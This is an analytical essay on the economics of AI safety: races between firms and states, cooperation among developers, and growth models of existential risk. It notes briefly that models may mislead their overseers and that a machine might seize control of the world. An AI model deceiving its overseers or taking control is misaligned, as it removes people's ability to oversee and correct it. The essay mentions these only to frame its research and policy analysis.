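People at leading AI companies have told Nielsen that all the important safety work is done by the companies or their partners, because it requires access to the companies' systems. He thinks they are sincere but wrong, and that this belief leads them to neglect dangers outside the technology itself.

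Some safety research does need powerful models. Researchers can't study how a model misleads its overseers if the model is too weak to do so. In the comments on his essay, Christiano admits that he had expected some more advanced safety methods to start working on fairly small models, and was wrong by a factor of about 100. This supports using powerful models but weakens his case for starting so early. As he concedes, researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and worked in the meantime on methods that suited smaller models.

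Researchers can also study a powerful model without helping to build one. Esvelt's group did useful research with a model that was already available, and probably added very little to capability. Nielsen weakly believes that open models are good for safety overall as long as companies and governments are building closed ones, because open models let more people look for problems. But open models also let people remove the safeguards.

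### Harm prevented now

Safety work prevents injuries even when it also helps sell products. A family that replaced a sulphur dioxide refrigerator with one that used CFCs was immediately safer, even though CFCs later damaged the ozone layer. If AI companies left their systems rude and unreliable to slow the industry down, they would hurt present users for an uncertain benefit to future people.

Christiano compares this strategy to lobbying against improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and voters resist new ones. The lobbying might keep taxes low, but the taxes people did pay would do more damage. He also thinks the delay would be partly illusory, because people would underestimate AI for longer and then rush to invest when they discovered what it could do, leaving less time to adapt.

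The rush is plausible but hard to verify, and a delay could still be valuable if governments used it to prepare. The argument about present users is stronger. It justifies companies making their products safe, but doesn't show that charities and governments should pay for the same work. A company already has a reason to fund safety that brings in customers, so a charity that pays for it may mostly save the company money. The same grant could support one of the other 9,000 researchers, whose work no company will fund.

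## Competing developers and the choice between speed and safety

A company's spending on safety depends on its rivals as well as its customers. A developer that moves staff from testing to building may finish sooner, and if the first to finish takes most of the reward, its rivals have a reason to do the same. Economists and political scientists have modelled such races, mostly with a view to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Nearly all of these models assume that making a system safer slows its development.

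### A race between equal firms

An example simpler than the published models shows how competition builds pressure to favor speed over safety. Suppose n identical firms race to develop a dangerous technology. Each puts a share v of its resources into speed and the rest into safety, and its chance of winning is proportional to v. If it wins, it causes a catastrophe with probability v. A firm receives a payoff only if it wins without causing a catastrophe.

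If two firms both choose a v of 0.1, each has an even chance of winning and a 90 percent chance that a win will be safe, so each expects 45 percent of the prize. If one firm then moves to 0.2, it wins two times in three and expects 53 percent, while the other expects only 30 percent. The other firm will probably respond, and both will keep speeding up until they reach an equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its choice alone.

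To find that point, let w be the share that each rival puts into speed. A firm expects to get

v(1 − v) / (v + (n − 1)w)

of the prize. The best v is where the slope of this expression is zero, and since equal firms choose alike, v equals w there. The result is v = (n − 1)/(2n − 1). The risk of catastrophe is therefore 33 percent with two firms, 40 percent with three and 44 percent with five. A firm with no rivals would win at any speed, so it could put almost everything into safety.

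The race leaves the firms themselves worse off. At the two-firm equilibrium, each expects 33 percent of the prize, whereas each would expect 45 percent if both stayed at 0.1.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this kind. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team can add at most 1 to its score by skipping precautions, so when µ is high, capability matters more than skipping precautions.

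A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team does not care which team succeeds, and when e is 1, it considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. This can happen because a team can know its staff and budget without knowing how hard AI is to build. If a team lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and each extra win is worth s × e. But the team would have won one time in n anyway, and the added risk to those wins lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain equals the loss when s = µ/(en). If µ is at least as large as en, the team takes every precaution.

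Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ at 2, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

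More teams and more enmity both raise the risk and, more surprisingly, so does knowledge of capabilities. When teams know all the capabilities, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows, and its safety equals the lead divided by the enmity. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80 percent. The second team could overtake it only by taking no precautions at all, which would gain it nothing. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take fewer precautions to improve their chances, but a team that knows no team's capability, including its own, can't tell whether it needs to do this.

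These results have exceptions. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, extra teams can reduce the risk, because weak teams are the ones that take chances, and they are less likely to win against more competitors. With µ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 4.7 percent for two teams and 4.0 percent for five. If µ and enmity are both low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

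Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams merge, build trust, and prefer lines of research in which skipping safety precautions saves little time. The last suggestion may be the most useful early on, while researchers can still choose among several routes.

### Whether a third rival makes things worse

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reaches the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. In this model, two rivals are the worst case, and adding more makes every developer more careful.

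Here every player ends up with some version of the technology, and the least restricted version determines whether everyone suffers a catastrophe, even if its owner loses the competition. That makes safety a weakest-link good, but each player also gains an advantage by restricting its own version less. Any player more cautious than the most reckless one can loosen its restrictions without adding to the danger, so in equilibrium all players choose the same level of safety. The player most eager to win determines how low that level is.

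With two equal players, a player who makes its technology 1 percent stronger raises its chance of winning by about 0.25 percentage points. With five players, the gain is only about 0.16 points. The extra risk of catastrophe is the same in both cases, so recklessness becomes less worthwhile as the number of players grows. In the race between equal firms, by contrast, a firm's recklessness harms it only if it wins. Going from two firms to five lowers its chance of winning from 50 percent to 20, so the expected harm falls faster than the benefit and recklessness becomes more worthwhile.

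So whether more rivals raise or lower the risk depends on whether a losing developer can still cause the catastrophe. A virus could escape from any laboratory, including one that is behind. A machine that took control of the world as soon as someone switched it on would better fit the models in which only the winner can cause the catastrophe. Polborn's result also requires that players value winning less than they fear catastrophe. If they value winning more, three players are more dangerous than two under his formula.

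### Racing for a prize with negative value

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) returns to the winner-only case and models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry puts more of them into speed, and AGI is more likely to lead to catastrophe if a firm reaches it.

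They also found that when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, a firm can expect to lose rather than gain from the arrival of AGI, but firms race anyway. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk reverses at the critical number. Adding two assumptions to the race between equal firms produces the same reversal. Suppose every firm would lose as much from a catastrophe as it would gain from a safe win, and firms discount the future at 10 percent a year. A firm that put everything into speed would take ten years on average to reach AGI, or one year with ten times the resources.

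| Firms | Risk with original resources | Risk with ten times the resources |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24% | 21% |
| 3 | 25% | 25% |
| 6 | 27% | 29% |

Speed now determines when the race ends as well as who wins. With two firms, each expects to gain on average when the race ends, so each hurries partly to end it sooner. If both have ten times the resources, the race will end soon anyway, so hurrying gains them less and they move some resources to safety. With six firms, each expects to lose on average when the race ends, so each holds back a little to postpone it. If they all have greater resources, the others will finish soon regardless, so holding back achieves almost nothing and each firm does less of it. With three firms, the average gain from the race ending is zero, so its timing does not affect their choices.

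If a safe win is worth 100, each of the six firms with the original resources expects to lose about 9 by racing, but it would lose about 16 by dropping out while the other five carried on. If nobody raced, no firm would lose anything.

In this extended example, the critical number is 2 plus the ratio of the prize's value to the loss from catastrophe. If a firm would lose ten times as much in a catastrophe as it could win, the critical number is 2.1, so even three firms race to build something they would all prefer nobody built.

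Fear of catastrophe still makes firms more careful. Without discounting, the two-firm risk falls from 33 percent to 20 percent when each firm's loss from a catastrophe equals the prize, and to 4 percent when the loss is ten times the prize. By contrast, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that the size of the catastrophe has no deterrent effect. In its model, players choose when to deploy, and because the same risk appears in every player's payoff, it cancels out of the decision. Shared danger seems most likely to restrain a developer who thinks its own precautions will make a difference.

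These models offer one explanation for why AI executives warn that AI could cause human extinction but keep building it. They also fit the complaint of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing to superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". But executives who thought the risk small and the benefits enormous would behave in much the same way, so their conduct is weak evidence for any particular model.

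### Policies for a race between firms

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that fewer firms, control of resources, binding commitments, and a cautious public project can help in some circumstances.

Limits on computing power should reduce risk when there are many firms, but could increase it when there are few. Dziuda therefore suggested to UChicago Harris that governments might limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. But a small group would then control a very powerful technology. In *How to stop the AI apocalypse*, the economist Basu thinks it more realistic to fear that a handful of very rich people will use AI to end democracy than that machines will turn on their creators. If Basu is right, it matters who would supervise the remaining firms.

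A commitment can help even if only one firm makes it. In the original two-firm example, suppose one firm commits to putting no more than 25 percent of its resources into speed. Its rival's best reply is to reduce its own share slightly, from 33 percent to 31. The risk falls from 33 percent to 28, and both firms gain, although the firm that made the commitment gains very little. That firm would lose if it went as low as 20 percent.

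The effect of a public project is harder to judge. UChicago Harris reports that a government project designed for safety could encourage private firms to be more careful, but in the two-firm example it makes them less careful. If an equally large public laboratory joins and puts only 10 percent of its resources into speed, the added competition leads the private firms to increase the share they put into speed to 36 percent. Overall risk falls only from 33.3 percent to 32.8 percent. A public project would probably do more good if it replaced a private firm or had far more resources.

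### Races between states

States may also race, and they have fewer ways to bind each other. In 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, heard that an explosion might set fire to the oceans. Polborn quotes Compton's memoir, which says it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Compton later decided that the project could continue if the chance of this was below about three in a million. Polborn notes that nobody could calculate the probability that precisely.

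Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, adapt the model by Armstrong and colleagues to two states. In the original model, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, so a weaker state sometimes wins, and they call a race more decisive when small leads matter more. More decisive races are usually more dangerous because cutting corners on safety is more likely to determine the winner.

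Luck also affects whether it is safer for states to know each other's capabilities. States with this knowledge may discover that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and cut corners. In one set of simulations with high enmity, openness was safer than secrecy up to a decisiveness of about 6, at which a lead of 0.1 in performance wins about 65 percent of the time. Above that, secrecy was safer. The warning by Armstrong and colleagues about too much information therefore seems to apply mainly to races in which luck cannot change who wins.

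Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union might have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were making them "like sausages". In 1961 the Americans, who had 40 missiles, learned that the Soviets had 4. By 1965 the United States had produced more than 1,000.

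They also argue that the race for the atomic bomb became more decisive as physicists learned more. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results. As the estimates narrowed, American scientists began concealing their work and the government spent heavily on the project.

These cases fit the model but test it only weakly. The number of missiles measures haste, but it is a poor measure of how much safety either side gave up. Emery-Xu and colleagues also note that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany was clearly losing, so a race that starts from fear of a rival can apparently continue for other reasons.

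*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that can delay deploying a technology. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait and learn more. These options lead to two results that the simpler models do not produce.

A close race to develop a technology can be safer than an unequal one. A state that is far behind tends to give up, and one that has caught up can compete with a version of the technology it understands. The danger comes from a hostile rival that is slightly behind and can win only by deploying something it does not yet understand. The leader may then hurry too, to finish before the rival causes a disaster. By this reasoning, other countries could reduce the danger by helping the rival catch up or by helping the leader pull further ahead. Stafford and colleagues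 caution against relying on either approach and suggest that reducing hostility may be better.

The other result is that a safer technology can make the race more dangerous, much as better brakes can encourage faster driving. In one example, states with fairly low enmity do not deploy their most powerful versions when each attempt has more than about a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, but always deploy them when the chance is below about 17 percent. Reducing that chance from 21 to 16 percent would therefore raise the overall risk. A much larger reduction would lower the overall risk, as would a small one between bitter enemies who would deploy the technology anyway.

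*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) treats the United States and China as players in a series of games. In the simplest, both would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each has an incentive to sabotage the other. Decisive new weapons and the possibility of a first strike make matters worse. Cooperation becomes possible once the model includes accumulating dangers that threaten both countries, such as misuse or loss of control. This result is more hopeful than the finding that shared risk cancels out, but it requires both governments to believe the dangers are real.

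A treaty could also give the lagging side something in return for restraint. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, describe a pact in which the leader shares some technical discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. Under the right conditions neither side gains by breaking it, so it needs no outside enforcer. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty works somewhat like this, since countries that forgo nuclear weapons get help with peaceful nuclear technology.

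### Cooperation among developers

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argue for cooperation among AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), because competition could lead companies to invest too little in safety even if all of them would prefer to invest more. Companies are more likely to cooperate when they trust each other, share the gains from success and the losses from failure, would lose little by cooperating with a rival that cheats, and would gain little by cheating.

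The two-firm example shows how large these incentives can be. If both firms keep a promise to put only 10 percent of their resources into speed, each expects 45 percent of the prize. If one cheats, it expects 54 percent and the other expects 27 percent. If neither makes a promise, each expects 33 percent. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither cheated.

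Sharing the prize makes cheating less attractive. If the firms agree that the loser will receive a quarter of the profits from a safe win, the equilibrium risk drops from 33 to 25 percent, even if they promise nothing about speed. If they agree to split the profits equally, neither has any reason to race. Such an agreement would have to be legal under competition law, which generally forbids rivals from pooling profits, and the winner would have to honour it after becoming far more powerful than the loser.

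Promises about safety are also difficult to check. A company can see when a rival releases a product, but not how many of the rival's engineers spent the year on testing. Askell and colleagues therefore recommend more outside scrutiny of AI development and joint research on problems that all companies face. They also recommend correcting mistaken beliefs about the race, because a company that wrongly thinks its rivals are reckless may become reckless in response.

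Developers' beliefs about each other matter most if the race is not really a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, disputes that common description. In Polborn's model, for instance, complete recklessness is always an equilibrium, but a much higher level of caution may be one too. Players who expect caution from each other then have no reason to cheat, because a small gain in strength is not worth the added risk to themselves, so they need reassurance more than punishment. Basu doubts that coordination within one country's industry would be enough, since a foreign rival could pull ahead, but does not think the lack of a global agreement would justify going at full speed.

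### When safety does not slow a developer

The results of all these models would change if safety helped a developer win. If buyers and investors avoid dangerous firms, so that a firm's chance of winning is proportional to v(1 − v) instead of v, the risk falls from 33 percent to 25 percent with two firms and from 44 percent to 31 percent with five. If they punish danger much more strongly, so that the chance of winning is proportional to v(1 − v)⁵, the risk is about 13 percent with two firms and 14 percent with five, so the number of competitors hardly matters. But buyers can only punish danger they can see, and a firm that expects to win everything by finishing first may not care much about customers in the meantime.

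Even without help from buyers, competition does not always push safety all the way down. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* begins with a simple model in which whichever of two equal players puts more into capabilities wins, so each keeps undercutting the other's spending on safety. It then removes some of the model's unrealistic assumptions, after which a firm's choice depends on the proportional changes in its chance of winning and in the chance that a win would be safe. When one of the two firms in the earlier example raised its speed from 0.1 to 0.2, its chance of winning rose by a third, while the chance that a win would be safe fell by only a ninth. If both firms were at 0.9, one that slowed to 0.8 would double its chance of a safe win and give up only about 6 percent of its chance of winning, so a selfish firm would slow down. In that example the risk settles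 at no more than 50 percent, however many firms join.

Shared safety research can leave the risk of catastrophe unchanged, because firms may respond by moving resources from safety to speed. Suppose all firms receive a discovery that halves the chance of catastrophe for any given division of resources. With two firms, each raises the share of its resources spent on speed from one-third to two-thirds, and the risk stays at 33 percent. Only a discovery that removes more than two-thirds of the danger lowers the risk, because the firms then run out of resources to move. If it removes four-fifths, they put everything into speed and the risk is 20 percent.

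Other kinds of research would keep more of their benefit. If a shared discovery prevents one particular failure, and so cuts the risk by a flat 10 percentage points, the two firms speed up by less and the risk falls to about 27 percent. Stafford and colleagues similarly suggest that researchers might sometimes wait to share safety results until they add up to a large improvement, or work on making a less powerful version safer so that states choose it instead. If someone is already using the dangerous version, waiting to share results leaves it less safe in the meantime.

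Shared research does much more good when something prevents firms from speeding up. If a law or an enforceable agreement held each firm's speed share at one-third, the discovery that halves the danger would cut the risk from 33 percent to 17.

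## Growing wealth and the willingness to pay for safety

A society gives up some safety for consumption, much as racing firms give it up for a prize, and how much it will give up changes as people get richer. Someone who already has a warm house and plenty to eat gains less from another thousand dollars than a poor person would, but has at least as much to lose by dying. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), a society that keeps getting richer will, under standard economic assumptions, "pivot to safety", accepting slower growth for a better chance of survival.

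In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) use this idea to argue that people who care about humanity's long-term survival should usually want technology to advance faster. They begin with a simpler argument that doesn't depend on wealth.

### Less time at each level

Suppose the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, A. Each level brings dangers, such as the ability to engineer a pathogen, and protections, such as vaccines. This kind of danger is a state risk, which *State vs. step risk* defines as a risk that comes from being in a particular state, so it builds up for as long as society stays there. (Transition risk, which comes from the act of developing something new, behaves differently.)

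If technology only moves forward, society passes through each level once. Cumulative risk is then the hazard rate at each level, multiplied by the time spent there and added up over all levels:

cumulative risk = ∫ δ(A) / Ȧ dA,

where δ(A) is the hazard rate at level A and Ȧ is the speed at which technology advances. Doubling the speed halves the time at each level, and so halves the risk.

For example, if a society spends 50 years at a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year, then 50 years at 0.3 percent, and is perfectly safe after that, it has an 82 percent chance of survival. If technology moves twice as fast, the more dangerous period starts 25 years sooner and perfect safety arrives 50 years sooner, which raises the chance of survival to 90 percent. But people who live during the first 50 years would have good reason to complain, because their own risk rises from about 5 percent to nearly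 10.

If the hazard rate never falls, or falls too slowly, cumulative risk is infinite and a catastrophe is certain sooner or later. A temporary acceleration then does not change whether it happens. So under these assumptions, faster progress either lowers cumulative risk or leaves it unchanged.

Stopping is the worst policy in this model. A society that stayed at an annual hazard rate of 0.1 percent would have a 37 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years and less than a 1 percent chance of lasting 5,000. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The hazard rate may have been much lower then, but people would have to go through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and if such shocks recurred often enough, one standoff would presumably end in catastrophe.

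Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out two large gaps in the argument. It gives no reason to expect that advanced technology will ever be safe. It also assumes that everything affecting the hazard rate speeds up together. In practice, people could speed up vaccines and discourage work that makes pathogens easier to engineer, which may well reduce pandemic risk more than changing the speed of all research would.

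### Paying for safety

To fill the first gap, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner, an imaginary decision-maker who chooses on behalf of everyone. Technology at level A would allow people to consume A, but the planner can have them consume only a fraction x of it:

C = A × x.

The rest goes to safety. It might pay for pandemic detection, or it might be income that people give up because the planner has banned a dangerous way of producing things. The hazard rate is

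δ = k × A^α × x^β,

where k is a constant. In the simulation α is 1 and β is 2, so doubling technology doubles the hazard rate if x stays the same, while halving x cuts it to a quarter.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is greater than α, so a society can always become safer by keeping its consumption fixed and putting all of its growth into safety. If technology doubles, for instance, x can fall by half without anyone consuming less, and the hazard rate also falls by half. They also assume that β is greater than 1, which gives safety diminishing returns.

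The planner maximizes people's total enjoyment over time, giving less weight to future enjoyment. The discount rate can take any positive value. The parameter γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. A 10 percent increase in consumption is worth the same to rich and poor people when γ is 1, but when γ is 2 it is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much.

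At first people are poor, extra consumption is worth a lot to them, and the future they would lose in a catastrophe isn't yet very valuable. The planner sets x at 1 and spends nothing on safety, so the hazard rate rises with technology. Eventually a little safety becomes worth its cost. From then on, the planner chooses x so that

C^(1 − γ) = β × δ × v,

where v is the value of civilisation's whole future to the planner. The left side is the benefit of a small proportional increase in consumption, and the right side is the expected loss from the added risk. Solving for the hazard rate gives

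δ = C^(1 − γ) / (β × v).

If γ is greater than 1, the numerator of this fraction shrinks as people consume more. The denominator grows because the future becomes more valuable, so the hazard rate falls.

Safety is a luxury good in this model, meaning that people spend a growing share of their income on it as they get richer. The hazard rate first rises and then falls, a pattern Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an existential risk Kuznets curve. Economists also use the term "Kuznets curve" for other problems that get worse and then better with development, such as pollution.

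Faster growth can also reduce risk by bringing forward the time when people will pay for safety. And a planner who expects faster growth has more to lose, so may spend more on safety even before the growth arrives.

### Why survival requires γ above 1

Long-term survival requires the hazard rate to fall fast enough for cumulative risk to stay finite, which in this model happens only if γ is greater than 1.

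When γ is above 1, life can only get so good, however much people consume. The value of the future levels off, but the benefit of raising consumption by a given percentage keeps shrinking, so the planner keeps buying more safety. In the long run, the hazard rate falls by a constant percentage each year.

With γ equal to 1, a given percentage rise in consumption remains equally valuable as people get richer. The hazard rate still falls, because the future keeps becoming more valuable, but only in proportion to 1/t, where t is time. If it were exactly 1/t a year, humanity would have a 50 percent chance of surviving from year 1,000 to year 2,000, then a 50 percent chance of surviving from there to year 4,000, and so on, with the overall chance of survival approaching zero. With γ below 1, the hazard rate levels off above zero.

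Trammell and Aschenbrenner set γ to 1.5, a central estimate from macroeconomics, where values above 1 are standard. But economists estimate γ from the behaviour of people at today's incomes, and the model requires γ to stay above 1 in societies far richer than any that has existed.

### What the simulation shows

The simulation starts in 1949, when nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. Technology grows by 2 percent a year, the planner discounts the future by 2 percent a year, and A starts at 2. With k at 0.00012, the hazard rate in 2024 is about 0.1 percent a year, matching an often-cited figure from the economist Nicholas Stern. It peaks at a little under 0.2 percent around 2049. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose the numbers partly to make the curve easy to see, so the date of the peak reflects their assumptions and is not a forecast.

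From 2024 onwards, humanity has about a 65 percent chance of long-term survival. Roughly nine-tenths of the remaining risk comes after the peak, because the hazard rate eventually falls by only 0.4 percent a year, taking over 170 years to halve.

By 2149 the planner gives up about 71 percent of what people could consume for the sake of safety, and by 2349 more than 97 percent. People in 2349 still consume about 17 times as much as in 2024. But no society has ever spent close to that share of its output on safety, and this one has to keep doing so for centuries.

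Early in the curve, the planner spends nothing on safety while the hazard rate rises. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this potentially unappealing. They can remove it by assuming that the first few dollars of safety spending are extremely effective, which doesn't change what happens in the long run.

They then calculate what would happen if technology jumped ten years ahead in 2024. Skipping that decade removes about 0.011 of cumulative risk and raises the chance of survival by 0.7 percentage points. A ten-year standstill at the 2024 hazard rate would lower that chance by about the same amount.

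These effects are small, and they matter for how people use the model. *Strategy* (2026), from the business newsletter 2PM, took the model to show that pausing "merely increases exposure time". That is true if nothing else happens during the pause. But if people used the ten years to find a way to cut all later risk by about 2.5 percent, that reduction would offset the harm from the pause.

Permanent changes matter much more. Solving the same equations with one value changed at a time gives these approximate results:

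| Change to the simulation | Chance of long-term survival from 2024 |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Growth of 4% a year from 2024 | 81% |
| Growth of 1% a year from 2024 | 42% |
| γ of 2 instead of 1.5 | 84% |
| γ of 1 | 0% |
| β of 1.5 instead of 2 | 44% |

Almost all of the gain from 4 percent growth comes from spending half as long at each level. The planner's greater concern for a richer future adds well under one percentage point. So in this example, wealth matters mainly because it makes the curve turn down at all.

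Catastrophe can be certain even if growth never stops. With the simulation's other values, cumulative risk stays finite only if technology grows faster than the fifth power of time. If technology grew in proportion to the fourth power, it would increase without limit, but society would get richer too slowly to keep cumulative risk finite.

In the December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) ask which rate of growth minimises risk and conclude that it is typically positive and "may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth raises consumption and lowers risk, so there is no trade-off. In a passage quoted by 2PM, they add that this rate can be finite if rapid experimentation is itself dangerous. This is more cautious than the earlier claim that acceleration typically reduces risk, since it allows that a society could already be growing too fast.

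Neither version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper supports deregulation. In the 2024 draft, they say that growth reduces risk largely because it brings strict regulation sooner.

### The value of a year of life

The economist Charles Jones had already studied how wealth changes the value of staying alive. In *Life and Growth* (2016), he argued that as people get richer, it may be best to slow economic growth, or at least to redirect innovation towards life-saving technologies. He applied the same reasoning to artificial intelligence in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024.

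He starts from estimates that a year of life is worth about $250,000 to a typical American who consumes $40,000 a year, or roughly six times that consumption. If consumption doubles, the ratio rises to only 6.7 when γ is 1, but to 13 when γ is 2, which makes a year of life worth more than a million dollars.

Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. Jones calculates that people should use it until a year of life is worth ten times their annual consumption, because beyond that point the 1 percent risk outweighs the 10 percent growth. If γ is 1, that takes 40 years, and over that time consumption rises 55-fold and the chance of extinction is one in three. If γ is 2, people should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57 percent and a 4 percent chance of extinction. If the annual risk is 2 percent,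 they shouldn't use AI at all, for either value of γ.

Jones also considers a single gamble in which AI either kills everyone at once or makes life permanently better. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting.

| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
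| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or more, even infinite consumption justifies only a small gamble, because consumption can improve life only so much. The benefit of living longer, by contrast, doesn't fade as people get richer. Jones assumes that AI might cut the annual death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200. People would then be accepting some risk of death in exchange for a lower death rate.

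Caring more about the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, a much lower discount rate reduces it from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI doesn't lengthen lives, but raises it from 30 to 91 percent if AI does. The 91 percent figure seems hard to accept. It depends on treating a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people, and Jones notes that many people would not consider these equivalent.

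Jones's work and *Existential Risk and Growth* share the premise that richer people value life more, yet Jones's work seems to recommend caution and the latter speed. They differ mainly because Jones compares AI with a world without AI that faces no existential risk, while *Existential Risk and Growth* assumes that the world is already in danger.

Suppose the world without AI faces a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year, which AI would permanently remove if the gamble succeeded. Under his formula, with γ at 2 and growth of 10 percent, the highest acceptable risk nearly doubles, from 4.9 to 9.6 percent. If the old danger would continue even with AI, the figure stays at about 5 percent. Someone who uses existing danger to justify a risky technology therefore also has to show that the technology would reduce that danger.

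### How much to spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that people will build advanced AI and asks how much they should spend to make it safer. He begins with Covid-19, which posed a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. In response, Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP, mostly by reducing economic activity. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large.

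US government agencies value an American life at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the average American produces in a year. How much of that people should actually spend depends on how much safety the money buys. Jones's rule is

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life,

where s is the share of GDP spent on safety. "Effectiveness" is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, and the value of life is measured in years of consumption. With an effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1 percent and a value of 180 years, the rule gives about 1.8 percent of GDP.

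That estimate of effectiveness was deliberately low. In Jones's main example, there is a 1 percent chance that AI kills everyone in ten years' time. Money can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which cuts the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. The best share falls to 8.3 percent if the original risk is 0.5 percent, or to 5.9 percent if money can remove only a fifth of the original 1 percent risk. These figures exclude the welfare of future generations. Including one future generation as large as the present population raises the share in the main example to 29.5 percent.

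Nobody knows the right values, so Jones also ran ten million simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. On average, the best amount to spend was 8.1 percent of GDP. About 65 percent of the simulations justified spending at least 1 percent, but in a third of them the best amount was nothing, usually because the risk was small and money did little to reduce it.

Actual spending is far lower. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that in 2020 the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk, or roughly a millionth of its output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates what people sacrifice for safety, since it leaves out income lost to regulation and money spent guarding against smaller disasters that also protects against the largest. Even a figure a thousand times higher would be only about 0.1 percent of output.

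Jones has since taken leave from Stanford to work at Anthropic, as Platypus Economics' *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?* discloses. He wrote both AI papers before the move.

### Does consuming less make a society safer?

The argument that wealth will reduce existential risk depends on a link between consumption and danger. In an earlier draft, Aschenbrenner assumed that risk rises with total consumption and falls with total spending on safety. According to a forum *Summary* of his paper *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad thought this was the best argument that humanity is passing through a temporary period of danger. But he objected that the most worrying risks are plausibly driven by new technology rather than consumption. If so, we have no particular reason to expect a society to become safer when it tires of consuming more.

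Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that their newer model is robust to this criticism. They are partly right, because in that model technology raises the hazard rate directly, even if consumption stays the same, and the curve still turns down under the right conditions.

But the planner can still reduce danger only by lowering x, which always reduces consumption. If x fell to zero, the hazard rate would too, no matter how advanced the technology was. The model therefore assumes that a society that knows how to do something terrible can make itself as safe as it likes by giving up enough consumption to avoid doing it.

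The forum post *Existential risk and growth deep dive 3* defends a similar assumption, arguing that ideas in a research paper do no direct damage and that a civilisation could safely know how to build nuclear weapons as long as it never built any. The post describes this as speculative and raises the question of whether nuclear weapons are much like a consumption good.

The defence works best for dangers that need large factories or laboratories, which a government can find and close. It works much less well for Nielsen's recipe for ruin, because a small group could use the recipe no matter what everyone else gave up. It also fits arms races poorly. The United States built more than 1,000 missiles, but not because Americans wanted to consume them, and a richer country that fears a rival can afford more missiles as well as more safety.

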